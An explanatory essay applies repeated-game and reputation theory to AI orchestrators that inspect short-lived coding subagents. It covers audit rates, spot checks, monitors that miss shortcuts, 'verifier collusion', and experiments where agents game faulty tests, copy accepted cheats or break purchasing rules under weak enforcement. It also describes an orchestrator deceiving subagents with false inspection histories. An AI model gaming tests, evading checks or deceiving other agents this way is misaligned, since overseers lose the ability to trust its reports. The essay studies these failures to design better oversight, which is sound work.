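The shop gets 2.5 by slacking on a random half of its customers, just rarely enough that they keep ordering the customised product. In the prisoner's dilemma, the long-run player can get 5.8 by defecting on four out of five partners who cooperate. The partners accept this because a one-in-five chance of 5 is worth as much to them as the certain 1 from mutual defection. So the extra payoff from visible randomizing can come at the partners' expense. Hiding the randomizing doesn't lower the long-run player's payoff in the first example, because its best profile there is U and M, which involves no randomizing.

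Fudenberg and colleagues also describe "target strategies", which can reach *v*∗ without permanent punishment or a public lottery. The partners track how much the long-run player has earned and compare it with a target, which is 2 per round in the coin-toss game. After D, the long-run player has earned 2 and is on target, so play continues as before. After U, it has earned 4 and is ahead, so everyone plays D and R for a round. It earns 0 in that round, which brings it roughly back to target.

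If the long-run player did not discount and cared only about its average payoff over an endless future, it could get the full 3. The partners could check whether it chose U about half the time over very long stretches, and the payoff lost in correcting short runs of luck would vanish from the average. The highest payoff it can sustain jumps from 2 to 3 when δ reaches 1, so in this kind of game a perfectly patient player is a poor approximation even to an extremely patient one.

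Another remedy is to make the randomizing visible. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a long-run sender who gives information to a series of short-run receivers. A patient sender can do as well as one who commits to a reporting rule, but only if monitoring is perfect and the best rule does not involve randomizing between messages. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) discusses a "coin and cup" that gets around this by hiding the sender's random draw from the current receiver but showing it to all future receivers. But the sender would rather not disclose the draw truthfully. In the coin-toss game, a player who reported its own tosses would always claim heads, so somebody else has to control the coin or the record of it.

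### When the partners see only a noisy signal

So far, the partners have seen every past action correctly. *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) extends the analysis to several long-run players and to public signals that are sometimes wrong. When players observe actions accurately, the upper limit for each long-run player is still its *v*∗. Noise usually lowers that limit further.

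They use the coin-toss game as an example. Suppose that after each round everyone sees a signal of whether the long-run player chose U or D, and that the signal is wrong with probability ε. Some punishments now follow a choice of D, and a noisier signal also requires harsher punishments to keep the player indifferent. Their method gives a highest payoff of

2 − 2ε/(1 − 2ε)

for ε up to 1/5. With a signal that is wrong 10% of the time, the long-run player can get at most 1.75. At 20%, it can get at most 4/3, which is what it already gets in the best Nash equilibrium of a single round. As ε approaches 0, the limit returns to 2.

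These figures cover only equilibria in which players base their choices on public information. When signals are noisy, several long-run players might also coordinate using private knowledge of their own past actions, and the paper leaves open what they could gain by doing so.

A later paper by the same economists gives a simpler formula for games like the shop's, in which the long-run player wants to be trusted not to cheat. In *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005), the highest payoff is

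payoff from behaving well − (gain from cheating) × *p*/(*q* − *p*),

where *p* is the chance of punishment after good behaviour and *q* is the chance of punishment after cheating. If the formula gives less than the payoff from a single round, repetition does not help.

The shop earns 2 from high effort and gains an extra 1 by slacking. Suppose customers see a bad review after 10% of high-effort days and 90% of low-effort days. The shop's highest payoff is then 2 − 0.1/0.8 = 1.875. If bad reviews instead follow 30% of high-effort days and 60% of low-effort days, the formula gives 1, which is no better than always slacking, however patient the shop is. When cooperation is possible, noise also raises the patience it requires. If every bad review triggers a permanent punishment, the shop in the 10% and 90% case needs a δ of at least about 0.59, compared with 0.5 when customers observe its effort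 perfectly.

Noisy signals are particularly harmful when a long-run player has short-run partners. Two long-run players can sometimes respond to a bad signal by transferring future payoffs from the punished player to the other. A short-run partner will not be there to receive a future payoff, so the only way to motivate the long-run player is to lower its payoff after some signals. When the signals are noisy, the long-run player will sometimes be punished despite behaving well.

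Checking more often does not necessarily help, because each check may reveal less. The 2005 paper considers rounds that become very short, with evidence arriving as occasional events. If the events are complaints, the shop can still do better than in a single round, provided that complaints are more than twice as common when it slacks. It cannot do better if the events are compliments, which are more common when it works hard. Customers would have to punish the shop for a round without compliments, but nearly every short round has none, even when the shop is working hard. Punishment would be so frequent that good behaviour would not be worth the effort.

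### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

Several assumptions stand behind these calculations:

- **Everyone sees the history.** Short-run players know what happened before they arrived. A new subagent sees nothing of earlier rounds unless something puts that information in its prompt.
- **The game has no known last round.** With a known last day, the shop's arrangement with its customers would unravel from the end, as cooperation does in the prisoner's dilemma.
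- **Everyone knows the payoffs.** If partners think the long-run player might be a type that always behaves in a certain way, the range of possible payoffs can change. In the coin-toss game, even a small suspicion that it always mixes equally can bring a very patient player close to 3.
- **Expectations are correct.** In equilibrium, short-run players know the odds with which the long-run player will choose each action. The theorem does not explain how they learn them.
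- **The long-run player is patient enough.** The propositions say that some δ below 1 is enough, but the actual threshold depends on the game.

Even if all of these hold, the theorem gives only a range of payoffs, as the ordinary folk theorem does. The shop can earn any average from 1 to 2 if it is patient enough. As Mailath and Samuelson explain, the theory gives customers no reason to think that a shop that has always worked hard is more likely to do so tomorrow. Customers will expect hard work in some equilibria but not in others.

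Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that when there is only one long-run player, its favourite equilibrium is a natural candidate for the one that will be played, which would put its payoff near *v*∗. They offer no guess when there are several long-run players, whose favourite equilibria may differ. The upper limit is therefore more reliable for ruling out outcomes than for predicting them. No equilibrium of the game can produce an outcome that requires a payoff above *v*∗, but an outcome with a payoff below *v*∗ may still never occur.

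## What an orchestrator can enforce on subagents that last one episode

The same method shows how much work an orchestrator can get out of its subagents. In an invented example, an orchestrator gives out a series of coding jobs, each to a new subagent. The subagent can work carefully, which takes 3 points off its payoff, or take a shortcut, which takes off nothing. It gets 10 points if the orchestrator accepts its work and 0 if the orchestrator catches a shortcut.

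The orchestrator cannot tell which kind of work it has received unless it pays 1 to inspect it. Otherwise it accepts the work unseen. Careful work is worth 8 to it, an accepted shortcut −4 and a caught shortcut 0. With the orchestrator's payoff first, the stage game is:

| | Careful work | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspect** | 7, 7 | −1, 0 |
| **Accept** | 8, 7 | −4, 10 |

The subagent's payoffs could represent its training reward, including a length penalty that discourages careful work. They could also represent a deployed model's preferences.

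Careful work gives the subagent 7 whatever the orchestrator does. If *q* is the chance of an inspection, a shortcut gives it 10(1 − *q*) on average. Care therefore pays if

7 ≥ 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* ≥ 0.3.

The subagent acts first, but the orchestrator decides whether to inspect without knowing what the subagent did. The game therefore works as if both chose at once.

### A single job

If the orchestrator and subagent play only once, neither can settle on a fixed action. An orchestrator that expected careful work would skip the inspection, but a subagent that expected no inspection would take the shortcut. The orchestrator would then want to inspect, and the subagent would go back to working carefully.

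In the only equilibrium, both randomize, so each must be indifferent between its two actions. If the subagent takes the shortcut with probability *s*, the orchestrator gets 7 − 8*s* from inspecting and 8 − 12*s* from accepting. These are equal when *s* is 1/4, and the orchestrator then gets 5 either way. The subagent is indifferent when *q*, the probability that the orchestrator inspects, is 0.3.

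*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a "solver" model that produces answers and an "auditor" model that decides whether to check them. It derives that each model's equilibrium behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. The audit rate equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by its loss if caught, which here is 3/10. The solver's rate of good conduct depends only on the auditor's payoffs.

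Raising the subagent's reward for accepted work therefore wouldn't make it cheat less. If accepted work earned the subagent 20 instead of 10, the inspection rate would fall to 0.15, but the subagent would still cheat a quarter of the time and the orchestrator would still get 5. Cheating would fall if each inspection took less from the orchestrator's payoff. If an inspection took only 0.5, the subagent would cheat one time in eight, and the orchestrator would get 6.5.

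### A long series of jobs

Now suppose the orchestrator handles a long series of jobs with no known end, and each new subagent can see which earlier jobs it inspected. It can promise to inspect everything. Subagents then work carefully, and it gets 7 per job. If it ever skips an inspection, it gets 8 for that job, but later subagents stop believing the promise and play returns to the single-job equilibrium, which is worth 5. Keeping the promise is the better plan if

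7/(1 − δ) ≥ 8 + 5δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3.

A 30% chance of inspection is enough to make care worthwhile for a subagent. At that rate the orchestrator would average 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.7, compared with 7 from inspecting every job. But subagents who see only its past decisions cannot tell whether it skipped an inspection because of an honest random draw or to avoid the work. Fudenberg and colleagues showed with the coin-toss game that a player whose randomizing is hidden, however patient, can average no more than it gets from whichever of its two actions has the lower payoff. Here that is 7, so spot checks gain the orchestrator nothing over inspecting every job unless others can verify how it chose them.

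To get 7.7, the orchestrator needs someone else to control the draw. For example, a separate program could pick a random number after each subagent hands in its work, and publish the number along with whether the orchestrator obeyed it. When the number calls for an inspection, the orchestrator can get 7 now and an average of 7.7 later, or disobey and get 8 now and 5 later. Obeying is better if δ is at least about 0.27. If the program carries out the inspections itself, the orchestrator has nothing to disobey and needs no patience at all. (At exactly 30% a subagent is indifferent, so a cautious developer would set the rate slightly higher.)

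The orchestrator can also do much worse than in a single job. If every subagent expects the orchestrator to accept its work unseen, they all take the shortcut. When a subagent is certain to take the shortcut, the orchestrator does best by inspecting, for a payoff of −1. The orchestrator's lowest equilibrium payoff is therefore −1.

Say δ is 0.9. The orchestrator accepts everything, and each time it does so, a public lottery moves play to the single-job equilibrium with probability 1/18. Its average payoff from accepting is

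0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × [1/18 × 5 + 17/18 × (−1)] = −1.

Inspecting also gives the orchestrator −1, so it has no reason to break the pattern. A patient orchestrator can get any average payoff from −1 to 7, depending on how subagents interpret its past inspections, so persistence alone does not guarantee careful work.

### Sanctions that arrive too late

All of this depends on the orchestrator's verdict changing what the subagent gets. Suppose instead that the subagent earns its 10 as soon as it hands in something that looks complete, and the orchestrator inspects it afterwards. Careful work still gives the subagent 7, but a shortcut now always gives it 10, so it takes the shortcut every time.

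The orchestrator can still catch every shortcut and throw the work away. That gives it −1 per job, which is the most it can get in any equilibrium, however patient it is and however complete its records are. If it could leave the job undone for a payoff of 0, it should not start subagents at all.

A sanction must lower the subagent's own payoff within its current episode. Threatening not to hire it again, or to give its successors worse jobs, does not deter a short-run player, because the loss would come in a later round that it does not care about. If such a threat did change a real model's behaviour, the model might care about later episodes, or it might work more carefully when a prompt sounds stern.

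During training, an inspection can deter shortcuts even if it happens hours after the subagent has stopped running, as long as the training algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward for that subagent's actions. A frozen or deployed subagent has no such reward to lose, so the threat of rejection deters shortcuts only if the model wants the orchestrator to accept its work and expects shortcuts to make acceptance less likely.

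Sending the work back is a weak sanction. Suppose a caught subagent may redo the job carefully and still earn 10, minus the usual 3 for careful work. If the orchestrator inspects at rate *q*, a shortcut gives the subagent 10(1 − *q*) + 7*q* on average, which is more than the 7 it gets from careful work whenever *q* is below 1. The orchestrator gets good work whenever it inspects, but the subagent has no reason to do good work the first time.

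Agarwal and colleagues built sanctions into training rewards and measured the result. Their solver, a small coding model, either wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor, a model of the same kind, could write a test meant to expose a bug. Training rewarded or penalized each model based on whether the program was right and whether the auditor flagged it.

In the version that worked best, a controller switched among eight sets of rewards as the two models adapted to each other. Wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all attempts and refusals. The figure stayed at about 60% with either of two fixed sets of rewards. The researchers had expected fixed rewards to struggle because two learners in an inspection game may not settle at its equilibrium. When the solver improves, the auditor has less reason to check. The improvement partly reflects caution. On a separate set of coding problems,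 the model trained with changing rewards gave fewer wrong answers than one trained with a fixed reward, but it also declined more often and solved fewer problems. The comparison rests on one training run per method.

### Inspections that miss things

A real inspection may overlook a shortcut. If it catches a fraction *d* of them, a shortcut gives the subagent 10(1 − *qd*), so care pays only when

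*q* × *d* ≥ 0.3.

A check that catches 60% of shortcuts has to cover at least half of the jobs, and one that catches 30% has to cover all of them. If the check catches less than 30%, subagents cheat even when the orchestrator inspects every job. False alarms raise the share of jobs that must be inspected, because they reduce the payoff from honest work. If inspections wrongly reject a fraction *f* of careful jobs, the condition becomes *q* × (*d* − *f*) ≥ 0.3.

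*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to companies that handle personal data. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in them has a 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% chance of finding any given fault. Over three yearly audits, the chance rises to about 69%. A company that will still exist in three years has reason to worry about all three audits, but a subagent faces only the one that affects its own episode. Its risk is therefore 32%, which is barely enough to deter the subagent in the example. The book's advice to improve detection before adding more audits therefore suits short-run players especially well.

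Checking was unusually easy in the project that reproduced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with 1,000 agents. Martin explains that the agents wrote in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. When a check takes almost no effort and catches nearly every error, the orchestrator gains nothing by skipping it, so it can get almost the full 8 per job without patience or a reputation.

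Most work has no such checker, and developers often use another language model as the judge. Zhang warns of "verifier collusion", in which a judge from the same family as the model it assesses drifts with that model during training until its verdicts carry little information. In the example, *d* would fall while the orchestrator kept inspecting, and its inspection record would look as good as before.

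### Prompts, smaller tasks and other models

An orchestrator has tools that an employer lacks, and several of them work without any threat.

The orchestrator can rewrite a subagent's prompt with clearer instructions, which may make careful work easier. If they reduce the effort it takes from 3 to 1, an inspection rate of 10% is enough to enforce it. Developers can also set how hard some models work. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* describes effort levels that control how much the model thinks, and recommends the low setting for uses such as fast subagents. It also warns that the model more often stops before the work is done at low and medium effort, and suggests adding an instruction to finish.

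Describing the sanctions in the prompt is riskier. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the prompt only stated the requirement, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, the model obeyed 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it obeyed every time again.

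If only the expected penalty mattered, a small fine would not lower compliance compared with no fine. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres where parents came late more often after a fine was introduced, apparently because they took it as a price. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, obeyed the rule with or without the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, but the drop for Gemini is far too large to be chance. An orchestrator that announces "we inspect 30% of jobs" may therefore encourage shortcuts in a model that would have followed a plain rule. Telling subagents to hurry may be worse still, since no model obeyed more than 9% of the time when the researchers combined an urgent deadline with neutral wording and weak enforcement.

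The fine in this experiment fell on the company, not the model, but the models still responded to it. This suggests that a deployed model's payoff can include its user's costs as well as what happens to its own work.

Splitting a job into parts can reduce the inspection needed to deter shortcuts. Suppose the invented job has ten equal parts, checking each part lowers the orchestrator's payoff by 0.1, and a subagent loses its whole reward of 10 if the orchestrator finds a shortcut. The orchestrator checks one random part of every job. A subagent that takes shortcuts in *k* parts saves 0.3*k* in effort but loses *k* in expected reward, so it does best to take none. The orchestrator's payoff is then 7.9.

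That is more than the 7.7 from visible spot checks, and nobody has to verify a random draw. Later subagents can see that the orchestrator checked part of every job. Since all parts take the same effort to check, it has no reason to favour any of them. The advantage disappears if ten subagents do one part each, because each then risks only its own tenth of the reward. The orchestrator would again have to check each part with probability 0.3.

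Choosing a different model can make more difference than any of this. Okamoto and colleagues found that compliance rates across the basic versions of the purchasing test ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending only on the model. Neither a model's benchmark scores nor its developer's account of its training predicted its compliance rate. In the example, an orchestrator that knew its subagent would always work carefully could accept everything and get 8.

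But a partial improvement may be worth less than it seems. Suppose half of the subagents always work carefully and the orchestrator cannot tell which. In a single job, the other half will take shortcuts half the time instead of a quarter of the time, so the overall rate of shortcuts stays at a quarter and the orchestrator's payoff stays at 5. The orchestrator gains only when more than three quarters of subagents are reliable, at which point it can stop inspecting.

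Developers can also block some shortcuts outright. In the Fermat project, according to Martin, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. A filter like this works without changing the subagent's payoff because it stops the action itself, but it can stop only the shortcuts it recognizes in advance.

### What happens when real agents see a rejected cheat

The inspection game assumes that a subagent knows its options and chooses between them based on their payoffs. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers a way to test this. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them instances of gpt-5.6-luna.

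Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that any correct program would fail. The instructions forbade bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test, for example by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected. In many of the experiments, agents could first open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

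These results, all for gpt-5.6-luna, come from several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized its author | 68% |
| A cheat assessed by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

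Part of this fits the inspection game. An agent that sees an accepted cheat can infer that inspections are rare or poor, so a shortcut looks safer. Just telling lone agents that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests had a similar effect. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and weren't told this.

The results for rejected cheats do not fit the prediction that agents will cheat less after seeing a rejection, which is evidence that inspections work, than after seeing nothing. When the AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Most agents copied the cheat even after news of a penalty. In the purchasing test, by contrast, news that another company had paid a fine raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 8% to 92%. One difference is that Vaid's agents could also see exactly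 how the cheat worked.

Different payoffs partly explain the gap. In the invented example, honest work earns 7, so a subagent has something to lose by cheating. Where the system labelled work automatically, honest code failed the faulty test and was rejected as surely as a caught cheat's. An agent that wants only acceptance then gains by cheating if it has any chance of escaping detection, however often the orchestrator inspects. Consistent with this, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those with an empty record.

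With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After an honest teammate posted a message in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two such messages, 2 did. The messages carried no penalty and made no inspection more likely, so payoffs do not explain why they worked so well. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the earlier cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

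Vaid proposes two explanations that the inspection game leaves out. The first is that an accepted cheat suggests the system tolerates breaking the rule, and agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The second is that the record contains working code for passing a test that every honest attempt fails. After a rejection, agents may no longer think cheating is tolerated, but they can still copy the code. An incentive model is likely to miss both explanations because it treats the possible actions and the meaning of the rule as fixed before play begins, while for a language model the record can change them.

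The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so such rankings may not hold in other settings. His own experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, and in most he planted the first cheat himself.

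An orchestrator that accepts a shortcut can therefore lose much more than the 4 points in the example, because the shortcut can also change how later subagents behave. Vaid recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. He leaves it to future experiments to determine whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

Replacing the subagent seems to reduce how much cheating carries over to the next problem. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record for that problem was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39% if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty.

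## What short-lived model calls must see for reputation to work

If subagents suspect even slightly that a patient orchestrator always inspects, most of the bad outcomes in its range of −1 to 7 per job disappear. But this works only if later subagents can see what the orchestrator did earlier, and a model call sees only the text it is given.

### How a slight suspicion raises the lowest payoff

Reputation models add uncertainty about the long-run player's type. It is probably an ordinary player that maximises its payoff, but it may be a commitment type, which always plays one fixed strategy regardless of its payoff. The player's reputation is the probability its partners currently assign to it being the commitment type.

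The most useful reputation for a long-run player is for the action it would choose if it could publicly commit to one. Economists call the payoff from that commitment the Stackelberg payoff. In the inspection game, an orchestrator that committed to accepting everything would get shortcuts and a payoff of −4, while committing to inspecting everything would get it careful work and its Stackelberg payoff of 7.

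*Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves that a patient enough long-run player gets at least close to the Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium, provided short-run players give any positive probability to the type that always plays the Stackelberg action. The Stackelberg payoff is what the long-run player could get by making a binding promise. *Lecture 9* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives a short proof using Bayes' rule, which is easy to follow in the inspection game.

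Suppose each subagent can see whether the orchestrator inspected each earlier job, and the first subagent thinks there is a 1% chance that it always inspects. An ordinary orchestrator decides to copy that type. After each inspection, its reputation changes to

old reputation ÷ probability that the subagents had given to an inspection.

A subagent takes a shortcut only if it assigns an inspection a probability of 0.3 or less. The inspection that follows then multiplies the orchestrator's reputation by at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3. Starting from 1%, the reputation rises to at least 3.3% after one such inspection, 11% after two, and 37% after three. A fourth would push it above 100%, which is impossible, so at most three subagents take a shortcut. The same limit comes from rounding down ln(0.01)/ln(0.3), which is about 3.8.

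In the worst case, those three subagents come first. The orchestrator gets −1 from each of them and 7 from every later job, for an average payoff of

(1 − δ³) × (−1) + δ³ × 7 = 8δ³ − 1.

That is about 5.86 if δ is 0.95 and 6.76 if δ is 0.99. The orchestrator can always get this much by inspecting every job, so it gets at least this much in every equilibrium, including those in which it doesn't inspect every job. Without the 1% suspicion, it gets −1 in some equilibria.

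A much smaller suspicion also works if the orchestrator is more patient. With a prior of one in a million, at most 11 subagents take shortcuts, and the guarantee is still about 6.16 if δ is 0.99. With a 1% prior, the limit is still three subagents even if they think it far more likely that the orchestrator always accepts work unseen. As Wolitzky points out, subagents only have to expect an inspection, and they can do so without being convinced that they are dealing with the commitment type.

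Reputation can also work when everyone knows which round is last. Without suspicion, cooperation over a fixed series of 100 jobs unravels from the end, and the orchestrator gets 5 per job. With a 1% suspicion and no discounting, it gets an average of at least (97 × 7 − 3)/100 = 6.76 per job. Economists first used this idea to explain how a chain store could scare off a series of possible rivals. Reasoning back from the last rival implies that the chain never fights any of them, but as Wolitzky recounts, a small chance that it always fights is enough to keep rivals out until near the end.

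*Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests* (Schmidt, 1992) explains why the guarantee depends on short-sighted partners. A partner that cares about later rounds may accept a loss now to learn more about the long-run player, so it may not play its best response even when it is sure what will happen in the current round. In this respect, short-sighted subagents are easier to steer than far-sighted ones.

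Schmidt's theorem extends the guarantee to far-sighted partners if the commitment holds them to their minmax value and the player building the reputation is patient enough compared with them. The inspection game meets the first condition, because a subagent can always secure 7 by working carefully, and constant inspection gives it no more than that. The shop's game fails it, because high effort gives customers 3 when the shop could hold them to 1.

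### Why some reputations wear out

A reputation for spot checks could be worth even more. An orchestrator that inspected a random 40% of jobs would get careful work and an average payoff of 7.6. If subagents assign some probability to the orchestrator being a type that does this, a very patient orchestrator is guaranteed nearly 7.6. If everyone knows it is an ordinary payoff maximiser, it can get at most 7.

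Such a reputation does not last. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study a game with the same payoffs as the shop's, in which customers see only a noisy signal of its effort. When reviews are wrong 10% of the time and customers know the shop is ordinary, its limit is 1.875, as calculated earlier. If they instead see a small chance that it always works hard, a patient shop can expect nearly 2, counted from its first day. Yet Cripps and colleagues prove that customers almost surely eventually learn that an ordinary shop is ordinary.

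The shop's success causes this. After a long run of good reviews, one bad review hardly changes customers' beliefs about the shop, so it can slack for a day, gain 1 and lose almost nothing. But if it keeps doing this, customers eventually notice that its reviews differ from those of a shop that always works hard. From then on, the shop can earn only what an ordinary shop could earn without a reputation.

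This is consistent with the earlier guarantee, because a discounted average payoff gives little weight to the distant future. A patient shop can earn close to 2 for so long that what happens afterwards barely affects its average, though it does matter to the customers who arrive late.

For an orchestrator, the result differs between full inspection and spot checks. If it has a reputation for inspecting everything and subagents see a complete and accurate record of its actions, a single skipped inspection shows them that it doesn't always inspect. The threat of losing its reputation immediately can therefore keep it inspecting forever. But subagents expect some skipped inspections from an orchestrator known for inspecting a random 40% of jobs. Cripps and colleagues show that a reputation for random behavior like this eventually disappears even when everyone sees every past action.

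Wolitzky describes two ways economists have made reputations last. One is to assume a small chance in every round that a new player of unknown type has replaced the old one, so partners never finish learning the player's type. This assumption might fit an orchestrator whose developer occasionally swaps in a new model. The other is to assume that partners have short memories.

### Short records and edited records

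Partners may need to remember very little for reputation to work. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) studies a game in which each customer sees only how often a seller worked hard in the last *K* rounds, not the order. Effort costs the seller less when the customer trusts the seller, unlike in the shop's game, where it costs the same either way. If customers believe there is some chance that the seller is a type that always works hard, a patient seller can earn almost as much as if it could commit to always working hard, even when *K* is 1.

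A longer record can make the customers worse off. Say *K* is 10 and the seller slacks once every ten rounds. A customer who sees one lapse knows the seller is not the committed type, but puts the chance of a lapse today at only about 10%. Trusting the seller is still the best response, so nobody punishes the seller, and it keeps slacking at the same rate.

Whether the long-run player can edit its record matters far more. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) analyses a game that includes the shop's game as a special case. At the end of each day, the shop can erase that day from its record at a cost *c*, which is less than the cost of high effort. Customers see the days that remain but not how many are missing, and they don't know how long the shop has been open. Some shops are honest and always work hard and never erase anything, while the others are opportunists.

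If customers are sure that a shop is an opportunist, they will not trust it. A shop with the best possible record could slack for a day and then erase that day from its record, so customers would not expect it to work hard.

If some shops are honest, an opportunist does work hard at first, because a long enough record of good days eventually earns full trust. But this takes so long that it gains almost nothing overall. When shops have a long enough expected lifespan, an opportunist's average payoff is at most

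1 + *c*(1 − δ)/δ.

With *c* at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, that is about 1.03, barely more than the 1 it would get from always slacking.

A spotless record no longer shows that a shop is honest, since an opportunist's record can be spotless too. Only the length of the record helps customers tell honest shops from opportunists. They expect long-lived honest shops to have long records, so they distrust any shop with a short one, including honest shops that have just opened. Pei finds that this happens even when only a small fraction of shops are opportunists.

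Rewriting a record is worse than erasing parts of it. Pei notes that if a shop could easily change a bad day in its record to a good one, an opportunist would never work hard.

Neither of Pei's models covers the inspection game. Both assume that good behaviour always lowers the long-run player's payoff in the current round, whereas inspecting gains the orchestrator 3 when the subagent has taken a shortcut. But the inspection game raises the same problem of telling an honest record from an edited one.

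### When the long-run player is a name

An orchestrator may itself last for only one task before another replaces it. *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) studies organisations and societies whose members are replaced in this way. It shows that they can sustain approximately any mutually beneficial outcome if members stay, and overlap with one another, for long enough. Subagents that run one after another do not overlap, so this result is of little use for them.

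Newcomers also need good information about the past. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, considers a society in which each generation may support the one before it and hopes for support from the next. If people know the past imperfectly, they can sustain this support only by randomizing. Randomizing works even with very little information, but small random differences in people's payoffs make the arrangement unravel, and nobody supports anyone. Yoon (2001), in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability*, likewise finds that cooperation fails in some kinds of game if newcomers see only recent history. A record of one round was enough for Pei's seller because the seller stayed in the game and might have been a committed type.

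A name can provide the missing continuity. In the theory of Kreps (1990), *Corporate culture and economic theory*, as summarised by Itoh (2016) in *A Retrospective*, the firm is an intangible name under which a series of short-lived employers make decisions. This works only if each employer has a stake in keeping the name's reputation good. The study notes *Kreps (1990)* (2010) describe one source of that stake, which is that each owner buys the name and can resell it for the same price if he has not abused it.

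In the shop example, suppose each owner runs the shop for one day, buys the name for a price *P*, and values the money from selling it the next day at δ*P*. An owner who works hard earns 2 and keeps the name saleable, while one who slacks earns 3 and makes it worthless. Working hard is therefore better if δ*P* ≥ 1. A buyer could earn 1 without the name, so the price must also satisfy 2 − *P* + δ*P* ≥ 1. Some price meets both conditions if δ is at least 1/2, the same patience a single permanent owner would need.

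A series of one-task orchestrators could share a name and a record in the same way. But each would need a substitute for the resale price, such as a reward that depends on how well later orchestrators do. Training that scores each task separately provides no such substitute.

### When the orchestrator writes the prompt

Applying these economists' results to stateless calls is an inference, since they were not writing about language models. The main difference is who supplies the record. Customers can talk to each other or read reviews, but the orchestrator often writes a subagent's prompt.

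If the prompt contains no history, an inspection can't improve the orchestrator's reputation, because no later subagent will know about it. Each job is played as if it were the only one, and the orchestrator gets 5. The 1% suspicion changes only how often an ordinary orchestrator inspects. It needs to inspect 29.3% of jobs to bring the expected rate to 30%.

If the orchestrator writes the history itself, a subagent that understands the situation should ignore it. An orchestrator that has inspected nothing can write "I inspected every earlier job" as easily as one that has inspected everything. Reading the claim therefore doesn't change the subagent's 1% suspicion, and the payoff is again 5. An orchestrator that does inspect everything cannot prove it, so it would benefit from being unable to edit its own record.

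If a subagent believes whatever its prompt says, the orchestrator could tell it that every job gets inspected, accept all the work without inspecting any of it, and collect 8 per job. This is deception, not reputation, because the subagent's expectations don't depend on what the orchestrator has actually done.

Training may limit this deception. If developers are still training the subagent, it will sometimes try a shortcut, and the orchestrator will accept it and earn 10 points. After enough episodes, training should make the subagent favour shortcuts whatever the prompt says about inspections. Its weights then work as a record that the orchestrator can't edit. Frozen subagents, like those used to train Kimi K2.5, can't provide this protection because their weights don't change.

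The most direct remedy is a log that the orchestrator cannot change. A separate program could record each inspection as it happens and put the log into every subagent's prompt, in a place where the orchestrator cannot write. Three details matter:

- The program should number the jobs. Otherwise an orchestrator that inspected 30 jobs out of 100 could show only those 30 and seem to have a perfect record. Pei's shops benefit from erasing days only because customers cannot count the missing ones.
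- It should observe the inspections themselves, for instance by running the tests, and not just copy down what the orchestrator reports.
- It should probably show verdicts without the rejected code, which many agents in Vaid's experiments copied.

Subagents also need a reason to trust whoever runs the log, which brings in the developer's own reputation for honesty with models.

Reputation can also serve purposes the developer does not want. An orchestrator could become known for accepting work that breaks the rules, and a reliable log would help it build that reputation. The developer may then prefer to withhold the history from subagents, so that each one starts without expectations based on how the orchestrator treated the others. The log is worth having only if it records behaviour that the developer wants subagents to count on.

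### What language models do with a longer record

The reputation guarantee assumes that subagents learn from a record as Bayes' rule prescribes. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, cites several studies in which language models learned from their prompts in roughly this way. Building on that, Kang proves that agents which infer each other's strategies from past play and plan ahead accordingly eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, even with limited memory. Agents that only predict the next move and respond to it, as a short-run player does, still reach an equilibrium of the stage game.

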